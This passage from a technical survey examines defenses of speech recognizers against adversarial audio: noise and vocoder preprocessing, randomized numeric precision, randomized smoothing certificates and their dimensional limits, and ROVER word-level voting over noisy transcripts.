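This is a far worse recovery than the 19.4% that Mendes and Hogan measured against the same type of attack. The shape of Mendes and Hogan's noise may have helped, but the recognizers and the strength of the attacks also differed, so the two experiments can't show whether it did. Żelasko and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the recognizers but do not say whether the attacks took the noise into account. If the attacks didn't, an adaptive attacker should do even better.

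Rebuilding the audio worked better than adding noise. Żelasko and colleagues passed recordings through a vocoder, a neural network that generates a waveform from a mel spectrogram. Under the psychoacoustic attack, this cut the ground-truth WER to 48.0% on DeepSpeech 2 and 37.4% on Espresso. But when the attacker computed gradients through the vocoder, the ground-truth WER on a noise-trained DeepSpeech 2 rose from 37.2% to 97.6%. The transcripts were also far from the attacker's sentence, with a target WER of 93.0%.

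Whisper tolerates noise better, and Gaussian noise protects it better against untargeted attacks. In a brief test by Olivier and Raj, noise with σ = 0.02 lowered the base model's WER under PGD at 35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6%, which is still more than one error for every three words. Raising σ to 0.03 increased the WER slightly, to 37.6%.

### Changing the precision

Pizarro and colleagues' precision-varying prediction leaves the audio unchanged and randomizes how the recognizer rounds numbers in its calculations. Each time it transcribes a recording, the defense picks at random one of three number formats that modern hardware supports. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits. FP16 and BF16 each use 16 bits. FP16 keeps about three digits and covers a narrower range of values than FP32, while BF16 keeps about two digits but covers the same range as FP32.

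Rounding errors build up over the many layers of a network, so the same recording gets slightly different scores in each format. This rarely matters for ordinary speech, because the right word usually scores well above the alternatives. After a Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker's sentence scores only slightly above the alternatives, and the attack checks this in one format. In another format, a small shift in the scores can change a word, which in an encoder-decoder model influences everything after it.

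Pizarro and colleagues trained four types of English recognizer in all three formats. They attacked 100 LibriSpeech recordings with the Carlini-Wagner and psychoacoustic attacks. In the table below, "seq2seq" is a recurrent encoder-decoder model, and the ranges cover the three versions of each recognizer. The last two columns show the share of attacks that still produced the attacker's exact sentence when the format was random.

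| Model | Clean WER, training format | Clean WER, random format | Carlini-Wagner success | Psychoacoustic success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 1.92–2.04% | 1.91–2.04% | 55–66% | 47–61% |
| seq2seq | 2.68–2.92% | 2.66–3.84% | 34–59% | 34–52% |
| Transformer | 2.15–2.18% | 2.15–2.18% | 45–69% | 85–88% |
| Whisper | 2.03–2.05% | 2.03–2.05% | 49–73% | 54–77% |

The defense barely reduces accuracy on clean speech. The main exception is the seq2seq model trained in FP16, whose WER rose from 2.92% to 3.84% because it made nearly twice as many errors when it ran in BF16. On German recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, random formats raised the WER of the CTC and seq2seq models by at most 0.15 percentage points.

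The protection is modest, however. The random choice matches the attacker's format one time in three, so about a third of attacks would succeed even if none worked in another format. Two of the seq2seq models came close to that limit. Most of the others did much worse, because many perturbations work in more than one format. On the CTC model trained in FP32, 72% of Carlini-Wagner attacks still worked after a switch to FP16, but only 17% did after a switch to BF16. Results were similar on 100 attacked German recordings, where 39% to 59% of attacks succeeded.

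An attack that failed by this measure may also have nearly succeeded. When the same CTC model ran in BF16, 83% of the transcripts differed from the attacker's sentence, but the target WER was only 26%, so most of the attacker's words remained. On Whisper, the transcripts changed much more, with target WERs of up to 93% after a switch of format. Pizarro and colleagues compared the attacked transcripts only with the attacker's sentence, so they did not measure how often the speaker's words came back.

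### An attack on all three formats

An attacker who knows about this defense doesn't have to guess the format. Pizarro and colleagues' adaptive attack minimizes

‖δ‖ + c · ⅓ · [ℓ₃₂(x + δ, t) + ℓ₁₆(x + δ, t) + ℓ_BF(x + δ, t)]

where each ℓ measures how far the recognizer is from outputting the target sentence t in one of the formats. Every attack succeeded.

On the German CTC models, ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks had an SNR of 19.0 to 20.0 dB, averaged over short stretches of the recording, and the adaptive attacks had 17.4 to 18.8 dB. The adaptive perturbations therefore had to be 1.0 to 2.4 dB louder, or roughly 12% to 31% larger in amplitude. This may overstate the increase needed, because the adaptive attack ran for 1,000 steps and the ordinary one for 4,000.

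With only three settings, very little robustness remains against an informed attacker, who can compute the exact average over all three and check that the attack works in each before sending the file. More formats would make the attack slower, but the attacker could still test every one. Gaussian noise has far too many possible values to test, so the attacker has to rely on EoT, and some draws may still defeat the attack.

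Pizarro and colleagues got a much larger effect by using DistriBlock's measure to check the recognizer's uncertainty in all three formats. To evade this combined detector, the attacker had to make the perturbation nearly as large as the speech or slightly larger, with values from −0.5 to 3.6 dB. The detector did no better than guessing against these attacks, so the benefit depends on a person hearing the noise. It also comes from comparing all three formats, rather than from a single random draw.

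### The limits of a single draw

Randomizing once makes the transcript depend on chance, even for honest users. The seq2seq model trained in FP16 made at least one error in 32% of clean LibriSpeech sentences when it ran in FP16, and in 59% when it ran in BF16. At least a quarter of the recordings would therefore be transcribed correctly in FP16 but not in BF16. If an attacker can submit the same file repeatedly, a perturbation that works in only one of three formats has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

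Adding noise once also gives no bound on how often the answer for a particular recording is wrong. The 73.7% recovery rate for sound classifiers is an average over many clips, networks and attacks. One attacked clip might return to its true label under almost every draw of noise and another under almost none, and a single run doesn't show which kind of clip it is. Estimating a clip's chance of recovery takes many draws on the same recording, and Olivier and Raj went on to combine such draws in a vote over noisy transcripts.

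## What does randomized smoothing prove when the output is a single label?

Running a classifier on many noisy copies of one recording shows how often it gives each label. If the noise is Gaussian and one label is common enough, that label provably stays the most common under any perturbation below a certain size.

Early voting defenses, such as Cao and Gong's vote over random samples, had no proof. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses, after two other groups had proved weaker versions. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on images, but the theorem applies to any input that is a list of numbers, including an audio clip.

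### The theorem

Take any classifier f and call the following the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here N(0, σ²I) means that the defender draws independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for every sample. Let p be the probability of the top label. If p is above 1/2, then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with

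‖δ‖₂ < R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to z. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. If a keyword classifier outputs "yes" for 90% of the noisy copies of a clip, the smoothed classifier still outputs "yes" under every perturbation of Euclidean length below 1.28σ.

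The general form of the theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability of the top label and no other label has a probability above p_B. Suppose "yes" gets 70% and no other word gets more than 10%. The one-label formula gives 0.52σ and the two-label formula gives 0.90σ. The two-label form even works when the top label has less than half the votes: 40% against 20% gives 0.29σ. The two formulas agree when p_B = 1 − p_A.

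The theorem holds for any f, including a neural network of any size or design. It also covers every perturbation within the radius, regardless of how the attacker found it or what they knew about the defense. Detectors and single draws of noise provide no comparable guarantee.

R grows in proportion to σ, but louder noise also makes the classifier less consistent, which lowers p. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, σ = 0.25 worked best at a radius of 0.5. The smoothed classifier labelled 67% of pictures correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified at that radius. At a radius of 3.0, the best σ was 1.0, and the two figures fell to 44% and 12%. The classifiers had been trained on noisy pictures, since a network trained only on clean ones often misclassifies noisy copies.

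### Why a small shift cannot overturn the vote

The noisy copies of a clip x form a round cloud of points centred on x. Perturbing the clip by δ moves the whole cloud by δ without changing its shape. The classifier gives label A to some region of the input space, and the defender knows only that this region holds a share p of the original cloud. The proof finds the smallest share of the moved cloud that the region could hold:

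1. At every point, divide the density of the moved cloud by the density of the original cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and doesn't change in directions at right angles to it.
2. Look for the worst region. It must hold a share p of the original cloud and as little as possible of the moved one. By an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, this region consists of the points where the ratio is lowest.
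3. These points all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For the region to hold a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, measured in the direction of δ.
4. Moving the cloud brings its centre closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖₂. The share with label A is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
5. This share is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With p = 0.9, label A keeps at least 61% of the copies after a perturbation of length σ. This guaranteed share falls to 50% at 1.28σ and 24% at 2σ.

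The classifier could be the flat-boundary one in step 3, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. Neural networks have more complicated boundaries, and a smoothed network may well withstand perturbations larger than R.

### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (they used 100) and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
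2. Run f on n new noisy copies (usually 100,000) and count how many get the candidate label. Call this number k.
3. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound for p. This is the value of p at which k or more matches in n copies would have a probability of exactly α, the accepted failure level.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch of copies must be new. A label often wins a small sample partly by chance, so counting the same copies again would overstate its probability. With the usual α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

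Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. A defender who needs only a label, without a certificate, can use a faster procedure that returns the top label if it is far enough ahead of the runner-up and abstains otherwise. If the votes from 100 noisy copies are split between two labels, the winner needs at least 67 at α = 0.001. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

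An attacker can exploit these abstentions. A perturbation slightly smaller than R can make the top two labels almost equally probable, so that a finite number of copies no longer separates them. The theorem still holds, because it concerns the true probabilities, but the system gives no answer. In a voice assistant, the attacker could block a command without being able to replace it with another.

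A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. If the defender certifies a radius R around the recording they receive, and the attacker's perturbation was smaller than R, the original recording would have had the same smoothed label. A larger perturbation could have moved the recording deep into the region of a wrong label, which the procedure would then certify. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input, which gets a certificate everywhere but is useless. Researchers avoid this problem in tests by reporting certified accuracy, the share of inputs with both a correct label and a large enough radius, but this requires knowing the correct labels. Cullen and colleagues also advise against showing certificates to untrusted users, because an attacker can use them to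 narrow the search.

### The sampling ceiling

If all n copies get the same label, the Clopper-Pearson bound is α^(1/n), which is still below 1. The largest radius that sampling can certify is therefore

R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound for p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.649 | 0.38σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
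| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

With fewer than ten copies, the procedure certifies nothing at this failure level, even if all the copies agree. With 16 copies, one disagreement reduces the radius from 0.38σ to about 0.13σ, and two make the procedure abstain. For the largest numbers of copies in the table, ten times as much computation raises the maximum radius by only 19%, so increasing σ is the only practical way to get a much larger radius.

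### The same radius in decibels

A radius of 3.2σ may sound generous until it is compared with the speech. Take a ten-second recording with 16,000 samples per second, so that the number of samples, d, is 160,000. Let the speech have a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.05 on a scale where full volume is 1, and let σ = 0.01. The Euclidean length of a signal is its RMS level times √d, which is 400 here:

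| Signal | Length | Speech relative to it (SNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | – |
| Added noise | 0.01 × 400 = 4 | 14 dB |
| Largest certified perturbation, 10,000 copies | 3.2 × 0.01 = 0.032 | 56 dB |

The defender adds noise 125 times larger than the biggest perturbation the certificate can cover. In decibels, the gap is

20 log₁₀(√d / 3.2) ≈ 42 dB

The speech level and σ cancel out, so the gap depends only on the number of samples and the number of noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, the certificate would reach 54 dB instead of 56 dB, while with 16 it would reach only 74 dB.

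The gap arises because only the noise along the direction of the attacker's perturbation counts towards the certified radius, and its standard deviation is just σ. The noise in the other 159,999 directions makes the recording louder and harder to recognize without increasing the radius.

A useful certificate would cover perturbations that are just too quiet for people to notice. Olivier and Raj estimated that people stop noticing them above an SNR of 20 to 25 dB, so 27 dB is a reasonable target. Certifying 27 dB in this example would require σ = 0.28, which puts the noise 15 dB above the speech, or at more than five times its amplitude. The classifier would then have to give the same label to all 10,000 noisy copies of the recording.

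Every tenfold increase in length widens the gap by 10 dB, from 32 dB for one second of audio to 52 dB for 100 seconds. Images have the same problem, since a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, nearly as many as ten seconds of audio. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures remain recognizable under louder noise, which can compensate.

The same may be true of sound when the whole clip has one label. A longer sample of someone's voice gives a classifier more evidence about who is speaking, so it may tolerate a larger σ. Extra length is unlikely to let a speech recognizer tolerate much more noise, because a longer sentence has more words to identify, and each word still has to be audible in its own fraction of a second.

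### Would a different kind of noise help?

Many attacks limit the largest change to any one sample (the L-infinity size) instead of the Euclidean length. Changing all d samples by a gives a Euclidean length of a√d, so a Euclidean radius R covers every perturbation whose largest change is below R/√d. In the ten-second example, this limit is 0.032/400 = 0.00008, or between two and three steps of 16-bit audio. The weaker of the two PGD attacks that Żelasko and colleagues used could change samples by up to 0.001, over 12 times as much.

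In 2020, three groups showed that there is little to gain from looking for noise better suited to this type of attack. The basic obstacle appears in a classifier that adds up all d samples in a clip and compares the total with a threshold. Changing every sample by a moves the total by a·d, while independent noise with standard deviation σ typically moves it by only σ√d. Changes of a few times σ/√d per sample are then enough to flip the vote. Altering the shape of the noise barely helps, because the sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian.

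*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of classifier to prove a general limit on the certified L-infinity radius. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across samples and has a fixed variance, the radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of samples in the input. Gaussian noise achieves this rate. With uniform noise, the radius shrinks faster, as 1/d.

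In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) also allowed noise that is correlated between samples. They proved that any noise that guarantees a fixed L-infinity radius for all classifiers must have variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the samples. Using Gaussian noise and dividing the Euclidean radius by √d is therefore close to optimal.

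A need for loud noise doesn't strictly rule out an accurate smoothed classifier, so Yang, Duan and colleagues regard it as indirect evidence of a limit on accuracy. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), they proved a limit on certified accuracy directly, and it holds even if the defender chooses different noise for every input. The proof applies only to methods that use nothing except the label probabilities. A method that also used information about the classifier's internal structure could in principle do better, but it would lose the main attraction of smoothing, which is that it works with any model.

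A similar limit applies to Euclidean radii. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a result by Wu and colleagues for any continuous noise that is symmetric around zero. It limits the certified radius to less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds roughly a share p of the noise. In many dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ. In the ten-second example, a radius of 5σ would still leave a gap of 38 dB.

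These limits apply to what smoothing can prove about an arbitrary classifier. An attack on a particular network may need a much larger perturbation, but the defender would have to show this by testing.

### Tests on audio classifiers

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified classifiers on Speech Commands, which has one-second clips of spoken keywords that they sorted into 12 classes, and ESC-50, which has five-second clips of environmental sounds. They scaled every clip to the same RMS level and trained a convolutional network on clips with added Gaussian noise. To certify a clip, they used 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of clips with a correct label and a certified radius above zero.

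| Recordings | σ | Certified accuracy | Median radius | Median certified SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.0080 | 84.0 dB |
| Speech Commands | 0.005 | 92.55% | 0.0160 | 78.0 dB |
| Speech Commands | 0.01 | 92.65% | 0.0320 | 71.9 dB |
| Speech Commands | 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.0640 | 65.9 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.0025 | 68.70% | 0.0080 | 91.0 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.005 | 68.53% | 0.0160 | 85.0 dB |
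| ESC-50 | 0.01 | 68.17% | 0.0320 | 78.9 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.02 | 65.53% | 0.0640 | 72.9 dB |

The median radius in every row is 3.2σ, the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify. For at least half of the clips behind each median, every noisy copy got the same label. The median therefore reflects the number of copies and shows little about the classifiers. It is the same for both collections, even though one classifier is right far more often than the other.

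The same radius corresponds to an SNR 7 dB higher on ESC-50, because its clips are five times as long and so have a larger Euclidean norm. Doubling a clip's amplitude while keeping the radius fixed raises the certified SNR by 6 dB. Park and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scaling and the SNR alongside the radius.

Their SNR figures imply that they scaled the clips to an RMS level of 1. With σ = 0.02, the noise was then very quiet, 34 dB below the signal. This helps explain why certified accuracy on keywords hardly changed, and it suggests that the classifier could have handled more noise. But reaching 27 dB on a one-second clip would take noise about 5 dB louder than the speech. The best median in the table, 65.9 dB, doesn't even cover the attacks on sound classifiers that Subramanian and colleagues studied, whose SNRs averaged 50 to 56 dB.

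Defenders can also add the noise after converting the audio into a log-mel spectrogram. With σ = 0.02, this gave a certified accuracy of 68.42% on ESC-50, compared with 65.53% for noise on the waveform. On Speech Commands it was slightly lower, at 91.59% compared with 92.10%. These numbers don't show which method is more robust, because the certified distance is between spectrograms in one case and between waveforms in the other. A change to the waveform that is too small to hear can greatly alter the logarithm in a nearly silent band, and so fall outside the region certified for the spectrogram.

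Park and colleagues found that clipping, which limits every noisy sample to the range from −1 to 1, lowered certified accuracy at σ = 0.0025 by 12.2 percentage points on Speech Commands, to 80.05%, and by 15 points on ESC-50, to 53.70%. The total difference between the original and processed clips was about 272 times as large as the added noise on Speech Commands and 231 times as large on ESC-50.

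Clipping would change the audio almost as much without the noise, because speech with an RMS level of 1 regularly goes beyond ±1. A change 272 times as large as noise with σ = 0.0025 has an RMS level of about 0.68, roughly two thirds that of the speech. The ratio is large mainly because the noise is so quiet. Ordinary audio files already stay between −1 and 1, so clipping them after adding moderate noise would affect few samples.

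The researchers also rescaled the peak of each noisy clip and found changes about 351 times as large as the noise. The paper's formula restores the original clip's peak, which should hardly change anything. The reported ratio instead fits rescaling the peak to 1. If a typical peak was around 8 before this step, the clip became roughly eight times quieter, and nearly all of the measured change was in volume.

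The certificate remains valid when the audio is processed after the noise is added, because the theorem allows any classifier. The defender can treat clipping, for example, as part of f. The certificate then covers the same set of waveform perturbations, but for the classifier with clipping included. Park and colleagues derive this, although they later write that clipping changes the set of certified perturbations. A defender should certify the system with the same processing it will use in practice.

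Researchers have also certified systems that identify speakers. In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024) averaged the voice representations of up to 100,000 noisy copies of three-second clips. The models withstood the attacks the researchers tried at perturbation levels well beyond those certified.

### Smoothing inside a speech model

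*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) instead adds noise to a compressed representation of the audio, in a voice assistant that listens and speaks at the same time. The assistant's encoder turns each second of sound (24,000 samples) into 12.5 frames of 512 numbers, or 6,400 numbers in total. A quantizer then replaces these frames, called latents, with entries from a fixed set of codes. Adding noise to the latents rather than the samples reduces the number of dimensions, d, by a factor of 3.75, but reduces √d by a factor of only 1.9.

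The assistant's replies can be of any length, so a separate language model sorts each reply into one of nine types of intent, which gives the single label the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't require f to be continuous, so it still applies despite the abrupt jumps in the quantizer.

Shamsaie and Modarressi added stronger noise in directions where the latents assigned to the same code vary more. Stretching the space turns this noise into ordinary Gaussian noise, so the usual proof applies. In the original latent space, the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. Their method certified up to 10 percentage points more decisions than using noise of equal strength in all directions.

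The proof only works if the noise has the same distribution for the clean recording and the attacked one. The method therefore fixes the distribution, either based on the clean recording's latents or as one distribution for all recordings. A defender who receives an attacked recording doesn't have the clean one, so only the shared distribution gives a guarantee they could rely on in practice.

With 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, the largest radius the method could certify was 0.616, and it certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5. These radii are distances in latent space, and converting them into a limit on changes to the sound requires knowing how much the encoder can amplify a change. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated this from sample recordings, so the converted limit isn't proved. By their estimate, the certificate covers perturbations up to about 26 dB below the masking threshold.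 The paper's attacks ranged from 20 dB below the threshold to the threshold itself, so it covers none of them.

The paper also reports that attackers could force a chosen response in 8.3% of attempts, down from 91.7% without a defense. That result comes from a model trained with noise but run without noise or voting, and the certificate doesn't apply to it.

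## How can many noisy transcripts be combined into one?

Randomized smoothing needs an answer that many noisy copies have in common, but noisy copies of a whole sentence rarely produce exactly the same text. Olivier and Raj got around this in their 2021 paper by voting on each word separately. Their defense has four steps:

1. Make 16 copies of the recording and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
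2. Optionally, pass each copy through an enhancement filter, which estimates the noise and removes part of it.
3. Transcribe every copy with the same recognizer.
4. Align the 16 transcripts and vote word by word, using a method called Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction (ROVER).

They tested it on LibriSpeech with DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer encoder-decoder. It was the first complete smoothing defense for speech recognition, since the one Żelasko and colleagues tested the same year had no voting step.

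Most later work on smoothing for audio, including that of Park and colleagues, Korzh and colleagues, and Shamsaie and Modarressi, avoids the problem of combining whole transcripts. Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) address it in *What Was That Again?*, where they choose a transcript through a tournament.

Olivier and Raj compared several ways of combining the outputs. These are DeepSpeech 2's word error rates on speech with added noise and no attack:

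| Method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy pass | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote on whole transcripts, 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| Averaging the model's scores | 25% | 62% |
| ROVER, 16 copies | 20% | 50% |

### Why whole sentences don't get a majority

The most literal version of smoothing returns the transcript that occurs most often, but 100 noisy copies typically give 100 different transcripts. Suppose each word has an independent 27% chance of being wrong, roughly the error rate at σ = 0.01. A 20-word sentence would then be transcribed correctly about once in 540 copies, or about once in 430 million at σ = 0.02. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but they show why 100 copies are far too few.

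If every transcript is different, each gets one vote and the choice between them is arbitrary, so the result should be about as good as a single noisy pass. This was the case at σ = 0.01, but at σ = 0.02 the majority vote was worse than a single pass. One likely reason is that two noisy copies are much more likely to give exactly the same transcript when it is very short or empty, so the few transcripts that repeat tend to be missing many words.

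### Averaging the scores

The defender can also average the recognizer's probabilities before it produces any text. All the noisy copies have the same length, so a CTC model divides them into the same frames. For each frame, the defender averages the probability of every letter over the copies and decodes the result as usual. An encoder-decoder model produces text one piece at a time, so the defender averages the probabilities for the next piece over the copies, picks a piece, and continues every copy from that choice.

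On DeepSpeech 2, averaging lowered the WER by only one or two percentage points. Small shifts in timing may be part of the reason. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, describes the frame-by-frame probabilities of CTC models as extremely peaked, meaning that one symbol gets nearly all the probability. Suppose three copies contain the same letter, but in frames 10, 11 and 12 respectively. In each of these frames, the average gives the letter a probability of 1/3 and the blank symbol 2/3, so a decoder that takes the most likely symbol in each frame would drop the letter.

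Averaging logits is also open to attack, because one over-confident copy can dominate the result. Suppose 15 of 16 copies favour "no" over "yes" by 2 logits (a probability of 88%). If the attack makes the last copy favour "yes" by 40 logits, the average favours "yes" by (40 − 15 × 2)/16, or about 0.6 logits.

With 16 noisy copies, averaging probabilities instead of logits limits each copy to 1/16 of the total, but a minority can still win if the model is confident enough on those copies. If the only options are "yes" and "no", and the model gives "no" 55% on nine copies and "yes" 99% on the other seven, the average for "yes" is 69%. This can happen in practice because attacks like PGD tend to cause unusually confident errors. A vote that counts only the top word for each copy gives every copy the same influence.

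### ROVER step by step

ROVER is much older than adversarial attacks on speech. Fiscus developed it at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to combine the outputs of different recognizers, and described it in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates* (1997). The two best systems in a NIST benchmark had almost the same WER, 44.9% and 45.1%, but made different mistakes. Of 5,919 segments with errors, nearly 1,500 were wrong in only one of the two systems. Combining five systems with WERs of 44.9% to 50.2% reduced the WER to 39.7%.

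Olivier and Raj apply the same procedure to a single recognizer, so the differences between transcripts come from the noise. Suppose someone says "turn the kitchen light off" and five noisy copies give these transcripts:

- 1: turn a kitchen light off
- 2: turn the chicken light off
- 3: turn the kitchen light of
- 4: turn the kitchen off
- 5: well turn the kitchen light off

ROVER first arranges them in a word network, which is a row of slots with competing words in each:

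1. Transcript 1 becomes the base, with one slot for each word.
2. ROVER aligns transcript 2 with the base by edit distance, which means finding the pairing with the lowest total cost of substitutions, deletions and insertions. "The" joins "a" in one slot, and "chicken" joins "kitchen" in another.
3. Transcript 3 is compared with the whole network, where a word can match any candidate in a slot. "The" therefore matches the entry from transcript 2 at no cost, and "of" joins "off".
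4. Transcript 4 has nothing to put in the "light" slot, so it gets an empty entry there.
5. Transcript 5 starts with "well", which has no counterpart. ROVER creates a new slot and gives the other four transcripts empty entries in it.

The most frequent entry in each slot then wins:

| Transcript | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | turn | a | kitchen | light | off |
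| 2 | – | turn | the | chicken | light | off |
| 3 | – | turn | the | kitchen | light | of |
| 4 | – | turn | the | kitchen | – | off |
| 5 | well | turn | the | kitchen | light | off |
| Winner | – | turn | the | kitchen | light | off |

The combined transcript is correct even though each of the five transcripts has one error, so selecting any single transcript could not have produced it.

The empty entry is counted like any other candidate, so "well" is dropped by four votes to one. The empty entry can also get the most votes when it shouldn't. Suppose 16 copies give five empty entries, four votes for "kitchen", three for "chicken", two for "kitten" and two for "key". Eleven copies contain a word in that slot, but the empty entry is chosen because their votes are split. Loud noise makes this more likely because it causes more missing words and more varied mishearings.

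Ties are common with few transcripts. When Fiscus combined three systems by counting alone, about 5,300 of roughly 30,000 words were tied, and ROVER settled them arbitrarily. He therefore also tried a score that takes the recognizers' confidence into account:

score(w) = α · N(w)/N + (1 − α) · C(w)

Here N(w) is the number of votes for word w, N is the number of transcripts, and C(w) is the average or highest confidence among those votes. With average confidence, α = 0.2 worked best on Fiscus's training data.

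Giving the share of votes a weight of 0.2 and confidence a weight of 0.8 would be dangerous for a defense. If 15 of 16 copies output the right word with a confidence of 0.6, that word scores 0.2 × 15/16 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.67. A wrong word from the remaining copy with a confidence of 1 scores 0.2 × 1/16 + 0.8 = 0.81 and wins. Confidence also helped very little on Fiscus's final benchmark, where it reduced the WER from 39.7% to 39.4% at best.

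Using other information only to break ties is safer. The *TID System for Speech-COSER Challenge 2026* (2026) breaks ties in favor of the transcript from its best single model. It also votes on punctuation and capitals separately, so that "light" and "light," count as the same word. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) breaks ties by average confidence. When that system combined only two recognizers, it failed a test on a handful of 500 clips because one recognizer output words where the other correctly output nothing.

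### Order and timing

Aligning all the transcripts at once would require searching a table with one dimension per transcript. For 16 transcripts of 20 words, the table would have about 10²¹ cells. ROVER instead adds one transcript at a time, so the result depends partly on the order. *Automatic Quality Estimation for ASR System Combination* (2017) gives an example in which a poor order causes an error that a better order avoids, and emphasizes the quality of the first transcript. A developer combining different recognizers can put the most accurate one first, but when the transcripts come from noisy copies of the same recording, there is no obvious one to start with.

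Word timings make the alignment more reliable. Suppose one transcript contains "go to the store" and another "go two store". Edit distance can pair "two" with "to" and treat "the" as missing, or pair "two" with "the" and treat "to" as missing. Both alignments have the same edit distance, but the second puts the vote for "two" in the wrong slot. If "two" and "to" occupy the same fraction of a second in the recording, their timings favor the first alignment. The manual for NIST's ROVER program describes an option that uses word timings to calculate the distance between words. Timings become more useful as σ increases, because noisier transcripts have fewer words in common to anchor the alignment.

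A CTC model like DeepSpeech 2 assigns symbols to individual frames, which gives an approximate start and end for each word. A Transformer's decoder produces text without assigning it to frames. Developers can use a separate model to align the text with the audio, or estimate the timings from the decoder's attention weights, which measure how strongly each piece of text depends on each part of the recording.

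### What the vote gains and how long it takes

With 16 noisy copies, ROVER removed about a quarter of DeepSpeech 2's errors at σ = 0.01 and a fifth at σ = 0.02, while a majority vote over 100 copies brought no improvement. But the resulting WERs of 20% and 50% are still very high for clean audiobook recordings, so Olivier and Raj also used enhancement and trained the recognizers on noisy speech.

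The remaining errors suggest that the copies tend to be wrong about the same words. If each copy independently got each word wrong 27% of the time, at least half of the 16 copies would be wrong on only about 4% of words, but the observed WER was 20%. Some words are probably so faint or unusual that almost any draw of noise hides them, so voting can do little to correct them.

Combining several recordings of the same sentence gives a similar picture. Liberman, Yuan and colleagues, in *Using Multiple Versions of Speech Input in Phone Recognition*, ran one recognizer on sentences that seven people had each read aloud. They measured errors in phones, the individual speech sounds. Their first method chose one complete transcript, the one that best fitted all the recordings:

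| Recordings used | Phone error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.3% |
| 2 | 28.4% |
| 3 | 25.4% |
| 4 | 23.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 6 | 21.9% |
| 7 | 21.1% |

Adding a second recording reduced the error rate by 5.9 percentage points, but adding a seventh reduced it by only 0.8. Liberman and colleagues also tried a form of ROVER that weights candidates by probability. Without a language model to favour plausible sequences of sounds, choosing a complete transcript gave an error rate of 30.7%, and ROVER gave 22.9%. With the best language model settings, the error rates were closer, at 21.0% and 19.2% respectively. Different speakers provide more variety than different draws of noise, so extra noisy copies may help even less.

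They also become increasingly expensive. Running the recognizer on 100 copies takes 6.25 times as much computation as running it on 16, but voting time grows faster than that. The network keeps an entry from every earlier transcript in each slot, so each new transcript has more entries to match. For N transcripts of L words, the total number of comparisons is roughly

L² · N(N − 1)/2

This is 120·L² for 16 copies and 4,950·L² for 100, which is about 41 times larger. Olivier and Raj chose 16 copies to balance accuracy and running time. *LV-ROVER* (2017) describes ROVER's complexity as high even with approximate alignment, and proposes a variant that can combine hundreds of outputs.

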